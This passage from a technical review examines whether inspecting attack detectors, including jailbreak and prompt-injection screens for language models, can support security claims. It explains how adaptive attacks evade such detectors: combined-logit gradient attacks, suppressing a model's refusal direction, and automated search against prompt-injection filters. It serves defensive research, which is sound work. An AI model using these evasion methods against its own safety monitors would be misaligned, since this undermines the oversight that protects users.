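The largest follow-up on attack detectors, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), shows how hard it is to link a suspicious feature to a cause. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. With the usual random split, a probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label a prompt correctly just by identifying its dataset.

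Fomin then looked for sparse features that depended on particular datasets. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after leaving out dataset i, its retention is

r = min over i of w₍₋ᵢ₎/w.

A feature whose weight is normally 2 but falls to 0.4 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.2. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Shortcuts made up 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 (44%) of the top 50 for Gemma 3 27B, another open model. Other reasonable cutoffs gave shares from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so checking how often each feature was active wouldn't have exposed them.

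When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the poor results on unfamiliar datasets. An analyst who saw only the list of shortcuts could easily have concluded that deleting them would repair the detector.

The evidence that sparse features handle unfamiliar inputs better is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they often did worse. In Fomin's tests on datasets left out of training, the dense probe did better on Llama (AUROC 0.912 against 0.838), but the sparse one did better on Gemma (accuracy 76.2% against 68.3%). *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives Anthropic's result some support. When both were trained on plain requests, a classifier that used only refusal-related features handled adversarial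 prompts better than a dense probe. Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Fomin repeated the attack with added text, so the evidence that sparse features help in designing better attacks still comes mainly from Anthropic's preliminary study.

### Attacks that raise no alarm

Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attacks and flags 950. An analyst could read all 950 explanations, find every one sensible, and still learn nothing about the other 50, because only flagged attacks have explanations. The detector might have missed those 50 for unrelated reasons, or they might all use the same trick.

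If the attacks a detector misses all use one trick, other attackers may copy it. Suppose 600 of next month's 1,000 attacks use it, and the detector catches the other 400. The explanations for those 400 alarms will look as sensible as before, and an analyst who sees only the alarms might think attacks have become less common.

Studies of explanations often look only at alarms. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), for instance, sampled up to 100 correctly detected attacks from each dataset, spread evenly across attack types, and explained why the system had flagged them. It also examined every false alarm in one dataset. Studying alarms can show whether explanations help an operator recognise a false alarm, but not what the missed attacks had in common.

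Anthropic's formatting feature, for example, had a negative weight, so it could never appear among the reasons for an alarm. If it kept the detector from flagging a prompt, there would be no alarm to explain. Bricken and colleagues found it by examining the classifier's important weights, including the negative ones, instead of reading explanations of alarms. Ranking all of a detector's features by importance can therefore reveal some causes of missed attacks. It can't reveal an attack that activates none of those features, just as the French phrase for "living room" did not activate the English feature.

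Checking a random sample of the inputs that passed is rarely a practical way to find missed attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector misses 5% of attacks, about one in 200,000 of the inputs that pass is a missed attack. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those inputs would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

Testing a detector on new attacks is a more productive way to find misses than inspecting its triggers. When Fomin left HarmBench out of training, the Llama probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's harmful requests at the default threshold. Inspection is useful after testing has found such misses, because an analyst can then compute which features kept the missed requests' scores low.

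### Whether people notice the faults

Inspection also depends on people drawing the right conclusions from what they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were essentially the same in all versions, so any difference in how participants behaved came from how the researchers presented the model.

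People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by following the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. It disappeared in the third, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment.

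An attack on a detector is also an unusual input on which a model makes a mistake, so an analyst who studies the detector's weights might overlook what is odd about the input. However, the participants weren't security analysts, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The last two experiments suggest simple remedies, such as asking analysts for their own judgement before showing them the detector's.

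In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people discover a faulty cue they don't know about. They trained image classifiers to depend on a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the dependence, they added the cue to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked with the cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if less than 10%.

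They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible faulty cues. Each participant saw a saliency map, the importance of various concepts, the most influential training images, or only the classifier's predictions.

People who didn't know about the cues gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made these people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among people who knew about the cues, only those who saw concept importance rejected the classifiers, with a median rating of 2. That method requires someone to specify the concept in advance, so it works best when the inspector already suspects the right one.

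The saliency methods also raised false suspicions, often highlighting the tag for normal classifiers that ignored it. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier sanity checks, was generally the best at highlighting a tag that the classifier did use, but it was also among the worst for false suspicions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

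Bricken and colleagues discovered a cue they hadn't known about. They were experts who had trained the classifier themselves, and they could read the texts that activated each feature. A saliency map, by contrast, can't easily show that a blurred background matters. Their discovery shows that experts can find an unknown cue this way, but not how often they would miss one.

Few studies have measured how explanations affect security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little evidence on how such aids affect analysts' decisions. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used non-experts to test an aid for investigating intrusion alerts and left tests with real analysts to future work.

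Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 analysts and 12 students to sort simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Their accuracy was 65% when they saw only the system's confidence, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and a reason they could choose to open. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

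These differences are large, but each person judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and nobody judged alerts without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary. The results also aren't broken down by whether the system's advice was right, so they don't show whether the explanations helped people catch its mistakes.

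*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) reports the effects of explanations separately for true and false alerts about security flaws in the software libraries that a program uses. Explanations helped people recognise true alerts faster and more accurately. With false alerts, people who saw explanations took longer and were no more accurate, apparently because the irrelevant details confused them.

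### Openness and secrecy

Anthropic's study shows that inspection can expose a real flaw, and that whoever finds the flaw can use it to attack. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly used the model's weight for bathrooms to invent an apartment that it would overprice, though their purpose was harmless. *SAFER* (2025) used safety-related sparse features in a reward model, which scores answers during a language model's training, both to clean and to corrupt the training data.

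The argument for keeping explanations secret is that they save attackers work. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) warns that explanations can reveal a system's architecture and weaknesses, and describes an attack that used SHAP to choose which features to exploit when planting a hidden weakness in a malware classifier. Explaining an alarm to the person who caused it is especially risky. If a system blocks a prompt, a faithful explanation immediately reveals the reason, which the person would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

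The case for openness is that other people can find and repair flaws too. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes a hypothetical malware detector that flags scripts for their suspicious variable names, so an attacker could evade it by renaming the variables. A correct explanation would show the developers what to fix, though it wouldn't itself make the detector safe. Outsiders can help in this way only if they can examine the detector. People outside the company that owns COMPAS couldn't examine it, so they could only argue about whether its scores depended on race.

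Secrecy may also protect a detector less than it seems to. The texts that Bricken and colleagues found by reading one classifier also fooled an unreadable one trained on the same data. An attacker who can get similar data could therefore build a readable copy and study it, even if the real detector and its explanations stay private. This is one reason to follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that attackers know how a detector works.

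A developer could show full explanations to analysts and outside reviewers but none to the sender of a blocked prompt, and could fix a flaw before publishing it. Fomin compromised differently, releasing the code for training and testing detectors but not the trained probes or the activations. Fomin argues that attackers already evade detectors in practice, so defenders gain more from knowing where their detectors fail. Withholding the probes probably does little to stop a capable attacker, since the datasets are public and each probe takes only minutes to train once the activations are available.

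## Whether inspection can support a claim of security

Anyone who learns what triggers a detector can try to avoid it, so a claim that the detector is secure has to hold against attackers who know its triggers. A developer who wants to base such a claim on inspection needs an argument with three premises:

1. We know what mark in an input sets the detector off.
2. Every attack that matters carries that mark.
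3. An attacker who knows the mark can't remove it and still succeed.

If all three are true, no attack that matters gets past the detector.

Inspection can show that a particular mark triggers the detector, especially if the inspector also removes the mark and runs the detector again. But it can't show what every attack looks like, because some attacks haven't been invented yet. It also doesn't show how hard the mark is to remove. To find that out, a developer needs adaptive tests or a proof.

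The detector described earlier checks each photograph against its camera's cryptographic code. Nobody can forge the code without the key, but an attacker can print an altered photograph and photograph the print with the same camera. The new file has a valid code, so the detector never catches this attack.

An attacker can also cancel the mark's effect on a detector without removing the mark, as the academic formatting did with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. An account of what triggers a detector must therefore also cover what can suppress it.

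### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some of the detectors were simple statistics and others were neural networks. Six did much worse than their designers had believed against an attack that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and evaded all ten.

Their basic method turns the two systems into one. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector has a logit Z_D that is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner added an imaginary class for "attack", with the logit

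(Z_D + 1) × max Zⱼ.

Suppose an altered image of a truck has a logit of 12 for "airplane", its highest, and Z_D is 0.5. The imaginary class then has a higher logit, 1.5 × 12 = 18, so the attack has failed. If the attacker changes the image until Z_D is −0.1, the imaginary class's logit falls to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and "airplane" has the highest. The classifier then mislabels the image and the detector does not flag it. An attacker can therefore pursue both aims at once with an ordinary gradient attack on this combined classifier.

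The table gives results for all ten detectors. Sizes are average Euclidean distances from the original image. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, size 2.26 |
| Second network reading pixels | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, size 2.31 |
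| Second network reading activations | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds on CIFAR-10, size 0.227 |
| Late principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only early components |
| Classifier limited to early components | Not reported | Succeeds more easily than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
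| Maximum mean discrepancy | Can't tell 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones | Not needed |
| Density of activations | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, size 3.81 |
| Variation under random dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, size 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image first | Stops 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no larger change |

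A detector's readability made little difference. Carlini and Wagner considered the neural-network detectors the least effective, but the simple ones that worked directly on pixels failed too. Maximum mean discrepancy couldn't distinguish the attacks even when it compared thousands of images at once. A version of it is among FeatureLens's 51 features.

The density detector measured how close an image's activations were to those of training images in the same class, on the theory that attacked images would have unusual activations. The rule was clear and the theory was plausible, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image scored as more typical than its clean original 80% of the time.

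The dropout detector held up best. It switches off random parts of the classifier, repeats the prediction many times, and flags the image if the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner first tried their standard combined attack, but the detector caught 60% of the images. They found that the score varied too much in size for gradient search to work well, so they wrote a new loss that made several randomly altered copies of the classifier all give the same wrong answer. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector withstood most attacks by someone who knew how it worked.

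### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Eight years later, many developers of language-model defences were still testing against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences, which aimed to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 people.

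Four of the defences were separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The automated search received each detector's confidence score and decision after every attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector that caught them would also have flagged many harmless ones.

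MELON, another of the 12, has a rule that anyone can understand. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, MELON attributes that action to hidden instructions. But hidden instructions can depend on the task, so they needn't cause the same action in both runs. MELON's designers knew exactly what would trigger it, but attackers could avoid the trigger and still get what they wanted. The search succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about MELON and 95% of the time when it used full information.

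*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences, including MELON and PIGuard, where static attacks had low success rates. The adaptive rate comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the static rate from 420 cases, so the selection may explain part of the difference.

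These results don't show how much effort an attacker needs to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed the attacks large amounts of computing, and warn that their figures aren't comparable between defences. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the human competitors collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, so passing an automated test is weaker evidence of security than withstanding skilled people.

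Detectors that read a language model's internal state have fared no better. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them, each with a loss that targeted its score. Detection rates fell to between 0% and 28% on Llama 2, and to 0% for all four detectors on Vicuna, another open model.

Their own detector, MTK, did much better. At each layer, it ranks a stored set of harmless and harmful prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It flags prompts whose ranks change unusually from layer to layer. MTK still caught 76% of the designers' adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

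A better attack would probably lower these figures. Ranks have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues had their attack reduce distances between activations instead. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout similarly optimised a poor target. The figures may also be imprecise. For two of the three losses Zhang and colleagues tried, 17 of the 18 published detection rates match multiples of 1/21 rounded to two decimals, so each may be based on only about 21 attacks. A rate of 76% on 21 attacks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 92%.

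MTK's threshold was also too low for real use. Zhang and colleagues set it to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that when MTK protected Llama 2, a threshold set this way flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Raising the threshold to return false alarms to 5% would let more attacks through, including adaptive ones. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing the stored prompts could improve detection of one kind of jailbreak but worsen detection of others. The prompts MTK flags therefore depend partly on which prompts its developer stored.

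### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Adaptive tests can break a detector, but they can't show that no attack would succeed. Tramèr (2022) provides another way to check a claim of robustness in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which proves that anyone with a robust detector of adversarial images could, in principle, use it to build a robust classifier.

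Suppose a system labels each input or rejects it as an attack. It is robust around a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

- If the system labels an input x̂, the classifier gives the same label.
- If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system doesn't reject, and gives the label of x′.
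- If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

This classifier is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the system labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an input that the system labels, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search might find a different input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x by the triangle inequality. The system doesn't reject x′, so its label for x′ must be right.

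For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The system says "cat" from −1 to 1, says "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving the cat by 8 or less can't make the system accept it as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it. The classifier searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, and answers correctly because the only accepted points in that range are labelled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the search covers 2 to 10, where the only accepted points are labelled "dog". The system still rejects this input, but the classifier mislabels it, which is why the classifier's guarantee covers only half the distance.

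Nobody could run this search on real images, because there are far too many to check. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. He concedes this isn't proven. If he is right, researchers should find a robust detector at distance ε about as surprising as a robust classifier at ε/2.

The proof works in the other direction too. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can search within ε/2 of each input and reject the input if it finds a different label. Neither proof depends on how the original system works, so making a detector readable doesn't avoid the difficulty.

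Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he calculated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector wrongly flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of attacks, and its classifier made errors on 5% of clean images. Its claimed robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%, whereas the best classifier's was 10% at half the distance.

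The claimed performance of 12 of the 14 detectors exceeded that of the best robust classifiers. The table shows seven of the detectors, including those by Miller et al., Feinman et al., Yu et al. and Roth et al.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
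| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

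Tramèr describes the 12 claims as far beyond the state of the art, which fits the first four rows better than the next two. The classifiers in the comparison date from 2022 or earlier, and a slightly better one could erase Yu and colleagues' two-point lead. Miller and colleagues' claim would remain surprising unless robust accuracy at the distance used in that comparison rose from 30% to 75%.

This check can only expose implausibly good claims, so a detector that passes it may still be insecure. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, but *Are Odds Really Odd?* reduced it to catching 1.7% of attacks.

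Most of the 14 papers never tested an adaptive attack, so their figures cover only a limited set of attacked images. The theorem requires the detector to be right about every input within ε. A detector can catch all 3,000 images that PGD produces and still miss many others at the same distance. Tramèr treats the published rates as claims about the worst case, and the designers could reply that they claimed only to detect particular attacks. That would answer his objection, but they could then no longer claim that the detector is secure.

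The theorem doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. Its proof adds two distances, so it needs a measure in which the distance between two inputs is never more than the total distance of going through a third. Tramèr points out that even stickers on images don't meet this requirement if the attacker's limit is the size of a single sticker. Adding a small sticker to one corner of an image, and then another to the opposite corner, takes two small changes. But a single sticker covering both corners would have to cover nearly the whole image, so the distance from the original to the final image is much larger than the two small distances combined.

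Jailbreak prompts have no agreed measure of distance and no clean original to measure from. If researchers measured distance by the number of words changed, the theorem would apply to attacks that change, say, at most ten words. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has no reason to respect that limit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a strong jailbreak detector, and researchers can't use it to spot implausible claims about one.

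### A mark tied to refusal

Inspection would best support a claim of security if it found a property that attacks cannot succeed without. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar propose Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector built around such a property.

RTV uses the model's refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models and that some jailbreaks work by suppressing it.

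The obvious way to use this direction is to flag prompts that align strongly with refusal. HiddenDetect, one of the four detectors that Zhang and colleagues attacked, does roughly this. Its weakness is that suppressing refusal both gets the model to answer and lowers the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues' attack cut its detection rate to 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna.

RTV instead looks for prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless prompts nor openly harmful ones. It measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers between −1 and 1. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance d₊ from this profile to the average harmless profile, and the distance d₋ to the average harmful one. The score is the smaller of the two:

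M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x)).

Suppose there were only two numbers, one from layer 18 and one from layer 32. Harmless prompts average 0.2 and 0.1, openly harmful ones average −0.3 and −0.4, and each number typically varies by 0.05. A jailbreak has 0 and −0.2. It lies 4 typical deviations from the harmless average in the first number and 6 in the second, so d₊ = √(16 + 36), or about 7.2. It lies 6 and 4 typical deviations from the harmful average, so d₋ is also about 7.2. An ordinary prompt would score about 1 or 2, so the jailbreak stands out.

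In principle, a prompt that matches the harmful profile should make the model refuse. To match the harmless profile instead, the attacker has to control all 15 numbers while still asking for something harmful. Derya and Sunar argue that matching the harmless profile conflicts with suppressing refusal. In the jailbreaks they studied, alignment was close to zero at layer 18, but later layers moved it back towards the harmful profile.

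RTV's AUROC was 0.99 on 164 of these jailbreaks. It caught all of them with a threshold set for 5% false positives, and 81% with one set for 1%. But this was a static test for RTV, because the jailbreaks targeted JBShield, an earlier detector. JBShield flagged a prompt only when two signals were both present, so an attacker could evade it by suppressing one. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks against RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The stronger one took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield and succeeded on 7% of about 100 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

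The 7% figure also depends on the automatic judge that scored the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that an attack's reported strength can change substantially with the judge.

The published formulas raise a more serious doubt. The adaptive attack minimises a term that is essentially λ/d₊², where λ is a weight. This term shrinks as d₊ grows, so minimising it would push a prompt away from the harmless profile and make it easier to detect. The formula may be a misprint, but of the five values of λ that Derya and Sunar tried, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hindered evasion. If they ran the attack as printed, the 7% is weak evidence of how well a competent attacker would do.

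The signs of the alignment values also make the claimed conflict hard to follow. In Derya and Sunar's measurements, harmless prompts have positive alignment at layer 18 and harmful ones have negative alignment, so making a harmful prompt look harmless would mean moving it in the same direction as suppressing refusal. In any case, a harmless profile can't itself prevent the model from answering, since the model answers harmless prompts. The difficulty must lie in keeping that profile while making a harmful request.

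Some existing jailbreaks may already do this. PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites a request until another answers it, produces fluent prompts that weren't designed to evade RTV. RTV caught only 29 of 50 (58%). Derya and Sunar explain that these prompts are naturally close to the harmless profile. So some jailbreaks never carry the mark, even if the attacks Derya and Sunar designed can't remove it. The natural next test would be to give PAIR RTV's score and let it keep rewriting, since Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, as PAIR does.

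RTV also hasn't been tested against attackers who can change a model's internal inputs directly. Bailey and colleagues used such access to defeat Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether the same approach would defeat RTV. They tested RTV on only one model, Llama 3 8B.

### Proofs and statistical bounds

A certified detector is evaluated with a proof instead of a search for attacks. Tramèr reports results for one that Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) built for CIFAR-10. For 37% of test images, the proof shows that no change within a distance of 8/255 can produce a wrong label without the detector rejecting the image. At 16/255, the figure is 32%. These figures are low compared with the 99% that detectors often score in static tests, but they cover every attack within the given distance, known or unknown.

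Sheikholeslami and colleagues' results also fit Tramèr's theorem closely. A certified classifier from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, so the theorem implies that a slow detector exists with the same accuracy at 8/255. Their detector runs efficiently and came within two percentage points of that.

For text, *Revisiting JBShield* mentions a certified defence called erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to hide it. The defence checks the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by deleting 1 to 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the filter is certain to flag it. A reader can follow this proof without understanding the filter. The defence can also show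 which shortened text the filter flagged, which is a useful explanation of the alarm.

The guarantee covers only text added at the end. If an attacker rewrites the whole request in fluent language, deletions can't recover the original. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the original request as harmful. Checking 21 texts per prompt also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the defence could wrongly flag up to 21% of harmless prompts.

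Without a proof, developers can put statistical limits on the miss rate. Suppose a detector catches all of 3,000 attacks in a static test. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

This limit holds only if the 3,000 attacks are a random sample of the attacks the detector will face. If PGD generated them all, the limit applies only to PGD with the same settings. Testing 30,000 such attacks would lower the limit to 0.01%, but it still wouldn't apply to a new attack method.

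Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 different attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the tries are independent. Carlini defeated AmI with the same kind of repeated attempts.

### What explanations can add to an assurance argument

Developers often have to convince other people that a system is safe enough to use. An assurance argument states a property of the system, presents evidence for it, and gives reasons why the evidence is enough. Explanations of a detector can help, but mostly as a way to test the argument.

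A reviewer who learns what triggers a detector can sometimes see immediately how to evade it. Carlini and Wagner traced one detector's signal to the border pixels of MNIST digits, so an attack could evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. One such discovery is enough to refute a claim of security. A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that a detector is secure, because it does not show what other attacks might do. Explanations of why a detector flagged particular inputs are weaker still, because they omit the attacks it missed.

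Explanations can also help developers state a claim that the evidence supports. For RTV, a defensible claim might be that it usually detects text that a gradient search has added to a harmful request, on Llama 3 8B, when the search didn't target RTV. The broader claim that RTV detects jailbreaks is false, given its results on PAIR. Knowing that RTV measures alignment with refusal helps a reviewer see why each limit applies. For example, another model would have a different refusal direction, and a fluent request might not disturb the alignment.

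A claim about a detector doesn't always require an explanation of how the detector works. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ supports a claim about how long skilled people tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak, even though nobody can explain why the classifiers responded as they did. But that claim covers only attackers with similar skill, time and access. To extend it to stronger attackers, a developer needs a reason to think they would face the same obstacle.

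Understanding the detector could supply that reason if it identified something every attack needs. For RTV, the resulting prediction is that prompts with a harmless profile don't get harmful answers. Testers could check this by collecting the PAIR prompts that RTV missed and counting how many got a harmful answer from the model. If many did, the mark isn't necessary for a jailbreak, and the test results would be the only evidence for RTV's security.
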